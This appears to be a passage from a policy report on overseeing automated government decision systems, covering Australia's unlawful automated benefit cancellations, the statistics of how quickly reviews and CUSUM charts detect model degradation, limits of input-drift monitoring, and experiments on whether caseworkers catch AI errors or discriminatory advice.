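A manager who lowers the threshold from 80 to 70 in one step has made a visible decision. Suppose instead that she lowers it by one point a month for ten months, and that each step adds about 9% to the number of flags. The first step raises the total from 500 to 546, and the last brings it to 1,200. The largest single increase is about 100 flags, or four more files for each of the 25 caseworkers. She could truthfully call each change minor, even though the total more than doubles over the ten months.

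Within a year, the supplier may install two security patches and retrain the model three times, and another team may redesign the claim form. Canada's guide exempts the patches and probably each retraining, and the form may not count as part of the AI system. By the end of the year, the original evaluation no longer describes the system in use, even though no single change was large enough to require a new evaluation.

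The existing definitions allow an agency to add these changes together. Officials applying OMB's test can compare the current system with the last evaluation, and the EU test uses the original conformity assessment as its baseline. But none of the four texts includes an instruction to look at the total, and the person approving an update is likely to compare it with last month's version. The FDA handles this better in its guidance by asking manufacturers to discuss the combined effect of all the planned changes. An agency could get much of the same benefit by comparing each new version with the last one it fully reviewed.

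Some changes of use have no clear starting date. In CERRE's example, a company licenses a general AI assistant for all its employees. Personnel staff use it to summarise applicants' CVs, and some begin asking it to compare the candidates systematically. The company never installed a hiring tool, and the assistant has no original conformity assessment to check this use against. CERRE is unsure whether the use should count as high-risk. It worries that a low threshold would make many ordinary users of such assistants providers of high-risk systems, with the duties that follow. That worry is fair, but a high threshold would leave some AI-assisted hiring without any assessment.

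### Australia: the law changed and the system did not

An Australian case shows what can happen when the only change is in the law. Since July 2018, people on unemployment benefits there have faced the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system of penalties for missing appointments, job searches and other required tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and the agency Services Australia pays the benefits and applies the penalties. Someone who repeatedly misses requirements enters a "Penalty Zone", where a first failure costs one week's payment and a second costs two. After a third, the person loses the payment altogether and must wait four weeks before applying again.

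An official at Services Australia first decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment immediately. This matched the law at the time, which required an official who found no reasonable excuse to impose the penalty.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may" in the rule on cancelling payments. Officials now had to decide whether cancellation was right in the person's circumstances, even if the person had no reasonable excuse. For example, someone might have missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the computer nevertheless went on cancelling payments as soon as officials recorded a failure. An official recorded the failure in every case, but officials didn't consider whether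 cancellation was right.

In April 2021, while DEWR was consulting on the draft bill, Services Australia asked what the removal of "must" would mean and called it "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that the bill was intended to support existing processes, not change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and it could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that position. Within DEWR, the policy team thought the lawyers knew the process was automated, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

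Both agencies' quality checks missed the problem for more than a year. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman found no assurance that those tests compared the software with the law. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported decisions, but its staff assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so the Ombudsman thought these checks were unlikely to have caught the problem.

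Outside lawyers raised the issue in September 2023, 17 months after the amendment, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, nearly ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped them in September, but concluded that once DEWR had the draft, it should have acted well before July.

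Officials and the computer made a total of 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but averaged 16% of people using the main employment service over roughly the same period. About a quarter of all those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

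DEWR began contacting them in June 2025. By 1 December, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445. DEWR compensated only those it thought would have kept their payments if officials had used the discretion properly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the process unfair, partly because people who disagreed had to produce evidence from up to three years earlier to correct the agencies' mistake.

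Routine maintenance harmed people in the same system. In August and September 2023, DEWR released fixes for two software errors that had kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. The fixes introduced another error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. DEWR's regular checks had found this error by February 2024. The checks could detect software that departed from its rules, but were poorly suited to detecting that the rules themselves had become unlawful. In a separate review completed in June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte confirmed that unexpected effects of successive system changes had harmed jobseekers.

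In August 2026, DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that these cancellations would stay paused until safeguards were in place, including human involvement in key decisions. DEWR restarted two other penalties on 26 October 2026 and expects to resume the rest in early 2027. The 2022 Act also required the secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards for people using digital employment services, but the framework was still a draft more than four years later.

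Few of the triggers above would have caught this. M-25-21 excludes software whose behaviour comes only from rules that people wrote, so it might not have covered the system. Canada's directive does cover rule-based systems that replace official judgement, but it applies to a system from 2018 only after a significant modification, and nobody modified this one in 2022. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions recommends ongoing monitoring and testing against the law after each modification, but only the monitoring would have applied here.

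To catch changes in the law, an agency could list in each impact assessment the legal provisions that the system applies, and require a review before an amendment to any of them takes effect. Notice of the amendment would not be enough. DEWR's audit committee received a report on new legislation twice a year, but somebody also needed to compare the new wording with what the computer did after an official recorded a failure.

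## How quickly can a yearly review detect a system that is getting worse?

If nobody notices that a system has changed, the next scheduled review may be the first chance to find any resulting harm. How long it takes to find that harm depends on how often reviews happen and how likely each review is to detect it.

### The average delay

Suppose a system starts doing harm at a random moment and continues until a review detects it. Reviews happen every T months, and each has the same chance p of detecting the harm, whatever the earlier ones found. The next review is between zero and T months away, so the average wait for it is T/2. If it misses the harm, everyone waits another T months. It takes 1/p reviews on average to get one that succeeds, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. So on average 1/p − 1 reviews fail first, and each failure adds T months:

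mean delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If yearly reviews always detect the harm, the mean delay before detection is 6 months. The delay rises to 9 months if each review has an 80% chance of detecting the harm, and to 34 months if the chance is 30%. An agency with a 30% chance could halve its delay to 17 months by reviewing twice a year, but keeping the yearly schedule and raising the chance to 80% would reduce the delay further, to 9 months.

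The formula assumes that the harm starts at full strength. A gradual decline is harder to detect at first and easier later. The formula also leaves out the time an agency takes to act after detection, which can be long. In the Australian penalties case, the department stopped the unlawful cancellations nearly ten months after the first warning.

### How many files does a review need to check?

The chance of detection depends heavily on how many files the reviewers check. Suppose a tax office uses a model that is more accurate than the fraud model. It flags 500 returns a month, and at launch 10% of its flags were found to be wrong on full investigation. The office wants its yearly review to detect a rise to 13%, which would mean 15 more people wrongly flagged every month.

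Reviewers compare a baseline sample from the launch period with a current one. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the *significance level*) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 13% (the *power*). The standard formula for the number of files in each sample, with p₁ and p₂ as the two shares, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

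The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Each sample therefore needs about 1,770 files. With about 465 files in each, the power would be only 30%, and the mean delay would be the 34 months given above. By then the office would have wrongly flagged about 510 extra people, compared with 135 over nine months.

Reviewers need far fewer files to detect larger rises. About 200 in each sample would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. In the fraud agency's example, the share of wrong flags among people born abroad rose from 60% in January to 80% in December. If investigators fully checked all 50 January flags and all 100 December flags, they would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the increase.

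Worsening within a small group is much harder to detect. If a group makes up 5% of the flagged returns, a simple random sample needs 20 times as many files, about 35,400, to include 1,770 from that group. Reviewers can avoid most of this work by sampling from the group directly, if they know who belongs to it. But the tax office flags only 6,000 returns a year, about 300 of them from this group. Even if reviewers investigated all 300 and had 300 more for the baseline, they could reliably detect only a rise from 10% to about 18%.

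The current sample also has to come from after the change. At 500 flags a month, it takes about three and a half months to accumulate 1,770 files. If the system started getting worse in November, a December review would mostly cover files from before the change.

### Four small reviews instead of one

The tax office could keep its baseline and split the 1,770 current files into four quarterly samples of about 442. Each review would have about a 40% chance of detecting the rise, but reviews would come every three months, so the mean delay before detection would fall from 9 months to 6.

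Testing four times a year also raises the chance of a false alarm, in which a test indicates a change that never happened. The chance is 5% with a single yearly test, but up to 19% with four. The office could make each test stricter to bring the yearly chance back to 5%, but their power would fall to about 22% and the mean delay would rise to 12 months, longer than with the single yearly review.

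| Design | Current files checked per year | Chance that one review detects the rise | Mean delay | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review of 1,770 files | 1,770 | 80% | 9 months | 5% |
| Four reviews of 442 | about 1,770 | 40% | 6 months | up to 19% |
| Four reviews of 442, stricter tests | about 1,770 | 22% | 12 months | up to 5% |
| Four reviews of 1,770 | 7,080 | 80% | just over 2 months | up to 19% |

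These delays are somewhat optimistic because the reviews all use the same baseline sample, so they aren't fully independent. If that sample contained unusually many wrong flags by chance, every later review would be less likely to show a rise. Allowing for this lengthens the first two delays to roughly 12 and 8 months. A larger baseline is therefore good value, since the office pays for it only once. With a very large one, the yearly review's power would be above 95%.

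### Adding up the evidence

Quarterly tests waste information because each one uses only that quarter's results. A system that performs slightly worse than the baseline three quarters in a row may pass every test, although the three results together are strong evidence of a problem.

A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. Suppose the tax office checks 148 flagged returns a month, again about 1,770 a year. It expects about 15 wrong flags a month at the old rate and 19 at the new one, so it uses the midpoint, 17, as its reference. Each month it adds the number of wrong flags to the total, subtracts 17, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The office investigates if the total passes 13.

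Suppose the monthly counts after the rise are 20, 16, 22, 19, 21 and 18. The running total goes 3, 2, 7, 9, 13 and 14, so the alarm comes in the sixth month, even though no single month looked alarming. On average, this chart takes six or seven months to detect the rise and gives a false alarm about once in 25 years. A rule based on single months, with equally few false alarms, would require 26 wrong flags in one month and would take nearly 15 months on average to detect the rise. Both figures assume the 10% baseline is known exactly. If the share of wrong flags jumped to 20%, the chart would usually detect it within two months, while even a perfect yearly review would take six months on average.

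Factories have used such charts for decades. According to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, the manual for a statistics program, they detect small shifts, between half a standard deviation and two, better than charts that judge each point separately. The manual cites a 1976 result that a cumulative chart designed for a shift of one standard deviation detects it about four times as fast. Researchers have since applied the method to medical AI, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes.

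Newer *sequential tests* let reviewers check the results as often as they like without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. One version, from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), recalculates the lowest plausible value of the current error rate after each new case. It raises an alarm when that value exceeds the highest plausible value of the original error rate by more than an agreed tolerance. These methods could suit public agencies, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that nobody had yet used them to judge whether evidence is sufficient for AI governance.

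### The cases nobody investigates

All these methods require the reviewers to know which decisions were wrong. An agency mostly learns this about cases it investigated, many of which it chose because the model flagged them. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes it as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if the agency checked the case and 0 if it didn't, and Y is the recorded outcome. An unchecked fraud therefore looks the same in the records as an honest claim.

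Officials' judgement makes this harder to correct. Suppose the fraud agency's caseworkers release 150 of the 500 claims flagged in January and investigators examine the other 350. The caseworkers may have had reasons that nobody recorded, such as a convincing explanation over the phone. A statistician therefore can't assume that the released claims resemble the investigated ones, even when the recorded facts are the same.

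In a simulated example in *Hidden Tails* (2026), a measure of losses in the worst cases was 0.64 among cases with visible outcomes but 0.78 in the whole population. A reviewer who had only the visible cases would have thought the system safer than it was.

The most direct solution is a random audit sample. Suppose investigators fully check 1,000 of the fraud agency's 9,500 unflagged claims in January and find 10 wrongful ones. The model then probably missed about 95 that month, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 175. Since it caught 200, it probably found about two-thirds of all wrongful claims. If the same check finds 20 a year later, the number missed may have doubled, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level, so the agency would need a larger sample to be confident.

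The review should also investigate some of the flagged claims that caseworkers released. Otherwise, no one will know whether the releases were right. *Hidden Tails* used 7,000 simulated records to compare selecting cases at random with a software method designed to pick the most informative ones. At 600 checks, random selection did slightly better on one measure of uncertainty and worse on another.

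*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on checking AI-generated labels in research data, recommends that people read a random sample of the unflagged records without seeing the outcome under study, which could influence their judgement. The fraud agency could similarly hide the model's score from its auditors. In medicine, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that AI has reported as normal without a radiologist.

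Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong and whom nobody suspects. In the January example, investigators would go through the finances of 990 such people. An agency can reduce the burden by paying their claims on time and auditing them afterwards, but the audit is still intrusive.

### Why stable inputs prove little

Because true outcomes are slow and expensive to obtain, many organisations monitor the incoming data instead. Banks commonly use the *population stability index* (PSI) to check whether current customers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. An analyst divides a variable such as income into bands and compares the share of people in each band then (qⱼ) and now (Pⱼ):

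PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

The sum runs over all the bands. The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. As a rule of thumb, *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality, treats a value below 0.1 as a very slight change and one above 0.2 as a significant change.

These cut-offs can mislead. Suppose a car plant closes and the share of benefit claims with a large deposit rises from 5% to 12%. In a month with 10,000 claims, the fraud model might wrongly suspect 700 more people. But with claims split into two bands, with and without a large deposit, the PSI is only 0.07, a "very slight" change. The index is even less sensitive to unfairness that affects a small group. When the flag rate for people born abroad doubled, the overall rate rose only from 5% to 5.5%, and a PSI calculated on flagged and unflagged claims would be 0.0005.

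The index can also give false alarms when samples are small, and a small agency that ran this check every night would soon learn to ignore them. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public income dataset, with no real change in the data. At a cut-off of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, on 12 with 150 and on fewer than two with 200.

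The deeper problem is concept drift, in which the correct decisions change but the inputs may not, as can happen when a new earnings limit is introduced. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested this with models for data in tables. They scrambled the correct answers in ten datasets but left the inputs alone, and accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine datasets, their monitor was hardly better at detecting the change than when there was no change to detect. On the tenth, it detected a slight change in the inputs that the experiment had caused by accident. Real changes are rarely so extreme, but a monitor that checks only the inputs cannot detect a change that leaves them the same, however large it is.

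Inputs can also change without doing harm. In a separate comparison on 14 datasets, Nguyen and colleagues found that a common test for changed inputs detected harmful changes at least 91% of the time on six of the seven datasets that had them. But it also raised alarms most of the time on five of the other seven, where accuracy had barely fallen or even improved.

Input monitoring is still useful as an early warning. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that banks use it because they may have to wait a year to see who defaults. They also note that these measures don't show how a change in the inputs affects the predictions. An alarm is a reason to investigate outcomes, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the system is still accurate or fair.

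An agency that has outcome data can monitor both the model's performance and its inputs, and *WATCH* (2025) describes a monitor for each. If only the performance monitor raises an alarm, the link between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. This would help a reviewer decide whether to look for a new law or a new group of claimants.

### How often do deployed models get worse?

The often-quoted figure that 91% of models degrade over time comes from a study by Vela and colleagues of 128 combinations of models and datasets. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that this isn't an estimate of the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and it isn't one for government systems either. Studies that follow one system over several years are more informative, though most come from health care. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent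 evaluations of deployed systems in employment and welfare.

The closest large example is a risk score that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) calculates for more than 5 million patients to predict who will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened to the patients. Among patients scored in the top tenth for risk, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. As a result, the final year had about 18,000 more false alarms than it would have had at the 2016 rate.

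A yearly review could easily have missed this decline if it had measured only overall accuracy, which was 89.9% at both the start and the end because most patients were correctly classed as low-risk throughout. There was no significant change between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and then the sharpest fall came in a single year, as the pandemic began. Two or three reassuring reviews would therefore not have been a good reason to review the model less often.

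Most of the fall occurred because the share of all patients who were admitted or died dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the score kept flagging about a tenth of patients. More of the flags were therefore wrong, even though the model ranked patients about as well as before. A reviewer might call the model stable on that basis, but would have good reason to raise the threshold if they were also responsible for the people it flags.

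A model's fairness can change separately from its overall performance. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models on VA surgery records from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023 on nearly 1.6 million operations. The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three models. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients.

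Davis and colleagues also tested versions of the models that they adjusted whenever monitoring showed that predicted risks had become less reliable for patients as a whole. The adjustments returned the accuracy gap between women and men almost to its original size for readmission and reduced it for deaths. For pneumonia, they didn't change that gap or close the racial one. An agency that monitors only the overall figures could fix the average and leave one group worse off. Even with this much data, the racial comparison covered only Black and White patients, because the samples for other groups were too small to divide by quarter.

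Some models keep performing well over time. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, and found little or no decline in its performance in later years.

Eight monitors that don't need true outcomes were also tested on three public datasets where models were known to do worse. Each monitor was set to allow false alarms about 10% of the time. With 50 new cases, the monitors detected between 27% and 98% of declines for heart disease records, 23% to 99% for tissue images and 4% to 83% for everyday photographs. No monitor was the best on all three. The monitor that detected 98% of declines for heart disease records detected only 4% for photographs, so an agency can't rely on a monitor's published results from a different kind of data.

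Even good results on public datasets may not carry over to a live system. As *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains, people usually don't know when real data began to drift, so researchers often test detectors on changes they have introduced. An agency can run a similar test on its own data, for example by altering a known share of the outcomes in a month of fully investigated claims and checking how many months its review would take to detect the change.

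## Do people catch AI errors in controlled experiments?

When the model wrongly flags a claimant between reviews, the claimant depends on a caseworker to notice the mistake. Many laws rely on this check, but Green (2022) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that most research suggests people can't perform it reliably. An office can rarely measure how often its caseworkers catch mistakes, because nobody knows the right answer to most of its cases. In an experiment, researchers choose which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow it.

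### Wrong answers about food benefits

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a benefit office. It tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, but don't decide the applications. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one answered alone. The other 94 also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, and the researchers varied how often these were right.

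| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the least accurate chatbots raised caseworkers' average accuracy, but wrong suggestions lowered it. Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions on which some caseworkers had received a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 38% of these correctly, compared with 73% for those who saw a correct suggestion and 18.5% for those who saw an incorrect one. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the unaided caseworkers got right. They cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds, although there were only four such questions.

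Given these figures, a chatbot can help on average and still do harm. If a is the share of its suggestions that are right, caseworkers' accuracy on the 35 questions should be about 0.73a + 0.185(1 − a), which exceeds the unaided 38% when a is above about 36%. On the easy questions, the chatbot would have to be right more than 80% of the time to avoid lowering caseworkers' accuracy.

The calculation assumes that people follow a bad chatbot as readily as a good one. This experiment supports that assumption, since how often caseworkers agreed with the chatbot didn't vary significantly with its quality. There was also almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it really was.

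Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22% without a chatbot. They couldn't tell when to trust it, so their errors didn't come only from trusting it too much.

### Discriminatory advice about jobs and loans

Discrimination is harder to spot than a wrong answer about travel costs, which people can look up, because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory AI recommendations. In the summer of 2023, it recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring and lending decisions, not government decisions.

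*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well. About a third chose without AI, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

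The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. They favoured women when deciding without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

This happened even though the professionals mostly disregarded the advice. When the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more money by following either AI than they did with their own choices.

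But a weak influence adds up over many decisions if it always favors the same group. If an employer makes 1,000 such choices and biased advice raises the share of men chosen from 50% to 55%, fifty jobs will go to men instead of women, even if no single choice looks wrong.

A University of Washington hiring experiment found a similar pattern with simulated AI suggestions. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations indicated the candidates' race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices tended to reproduce whatever bias the researchers had built into the suggestions.

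### Advice that fits what people already think

People may also follow advice when it fits their existing beliefs or stereotypes and ignore it otherwise, which researchers call *selective adherence*. This is a particular worry in government because an official who believes that some group cheats would then accept the model's mistakes about that group while catching its mistakes about everyone else.

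Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested both this and automation bias in three survey experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made decisions about teachers' employment after seeing a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence in the file. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Participants may still have often followed bad advice from both sources.

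In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the design with more than 1,300 civil servants and found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the officials had become more alert to discrimination after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. That may well be right, but the experiment couldn't test it. If it is, officials might become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

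A different kind of prior belief, professional judgement, influenced Dutch police officers. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 officers to imagine helping to seal off an area after a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two locations. For the cash machine robbery, only one of these was near the motorway, where officers expect robbers to flee.

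Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.3 when it matched the usual professional view and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it didn't. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of going where the AI suggested, though this link was only just statistically significant. Trust was about 0.4 points higher for expected advice than for unexpected advice, which would correspond to only about 10% higher odds of following the expected advice.

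Selten and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because officers who weigh advice against their own knowledge can correct a faulty system. But the experiment didn't classify either location as correct, so it shows which advice officers trust, not whether they would notice when the AI was wrong. An officer who trusts only advice that matches his own judgment will reject some errors along with some useful advice he didn't expect, and will miss any error he would have made himself.

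Later experiments give less support to the idea that AI strengthens people's prejudices. In the Joint Research Centre's data, professionals who said they preferred men or Germans were more likely to choose them, but this link was equally strong with and without AI. In the food benefits experiment, changing a client's age or gender made no significant difference to accuracy when it didn't change the right answer. Officials bring their own preferences to a case, and AI advice often fails to remove them, but it is still unsettled whether the advice makes them worse.

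### Is a person with AI better than the AI alone?

Single experiments can differ because of their tasks or participants, so it helps to combine many of them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

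The researchers expressed each comparison as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

People working with AI did better than people alone (average g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (average g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as most officials do with benefit claims, the second average was −0.27.

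The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

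A little algebra suggests why. Suppose a share a of the AI's advice is right. The person accepts a share c of the right advice and corrects a share r of the wrong advice:

joint accuracy = ac + (1 − a)r

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy, a, only if the errors the person corrects, (1 − a)r, outnumber the right answers she overrules, a(1 − c). If the AI is right 60% of the time and she corrects half of its errors, she improves on its accuracy only if she overrules fewer than a third of its right answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that limit falls to one in 18. People who correct the same share of errors as before can therefore stop improving the result because the AI got better.

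So g can be negative even when people catch many of the AI's errors, if they introduce more than they catch. The fraud agency is fairly well placed because only four in ten of its model's flags prove right, and a caseworker who reads the file carefully could easily do better. If the supplier improves the model until nine in ten flags are right, the same caseworker might do more harm than good on average.

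Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The AI agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the results match those of the earlier experiments, and the two sets have almost no studies in common.

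An agency should not use either average alone to decide whether to keep its caseworkers. The scores mostly count all mistakes equally, but wrongly withholding a family's rent money is much more serious than missing a £20 overpayment. The law may also require a human decision, whatever the effect on accuracy.

### Do explanations and feedback help?

There is little evidence that showing people an AI's reasons helps them tell good advice from bad. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI together performed compared with the better of the two alone. Selten and colleagues gave some of the police officers in their experiment a short reason for each recommendation, for example that robbers often flee by motorway, and found no significant effect on trust. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's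 experiment could see how much each characteristic, including gender, had counted in the AI's grade, but the discriminatory AI still changed their choices.

The 2026 analysis found that AI with explanations was associated with larger gains over people working alone, which may mean that explanations from newer systems are more useful. The result doesn't establish that people caught more errors, because a persuasive explanation can raise average performance by getting people to accept more of the advice, including the wrong advice.

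Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether the advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked which studies in the 2024 analysis had told participants the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers had done so in any condition. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants had both explanations and feedback, the combination seemed to do better (g = 0.30), but the range of plausible values (−0.18 to 0.48) included no benefit.

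None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference. There is also evidence against feedback being the cause. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers described their own experiment, in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after getting an explanation of the algorithm and using it for several rounds.

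The fraud agency could also give its caseworkers only slow and incomplete feedback, since investigations take months and don't cover the claims caseworkers release. Berger and colleagues caution that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

### Training, warnings and deciding first

Some evidence suggests that training helps, but most of it comes from comparing different groups of people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group judged AI more realistically and was less prone to automation bias, which the researchers attribute partly to training in decision-making and in AI. But people at a military academy differ from the public in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. The researchers also found that reducing automation bias doesn't necessarily reduce algorithm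 aversion. Training that only teaches caseworkers to be suspicious of AI could therefore lead them to overrule good advice more often.

In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences. The reduction was modest, but the test is easy to give. The result provides little evidence of how long the effect lasts, and officials who take the test during training may have forgotten it a few months later.

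Warnings seem even less effective. The Joint Research Centre's researchers told participants that the generic AI took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed it as often as they followed the fair AI. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found only limited evidence that warnings work, and that a warning can also reduce trust in accurate advice. A general statement that "40% of flags are right" has the same limitation, because a caseworker can learn from it how suspicious to be on average but not which of her 20 files to suspect.

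Better evidence supports making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested this and two other ways of getting people to stop and think, using choices about food and nutrition. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation. They didn't eliminate it, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. This is a problem in an office, where staff can find ways around a step that annoys them.

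This remedy would also be hard to apply to a fraud queue. If a caseworker only receives files that the model has flagged, she knows its advice before she opens them. The agency would have to mix in unflagged claims and hide the scores so that she could reach her own view first. If she reviews twenty flagged files a month, adding twenty unflagged ones would double her caseload, although the agency could also use the added files as part of a random audit sample.

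### Accountability and dividing the work

People tend to examine a decision more thoroughly when they expect to answer for it. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites older research in which this accountability reduced automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how strong the bias is. Neither gives a figure for public officials, so they don't justify promising an agency any particular gain.

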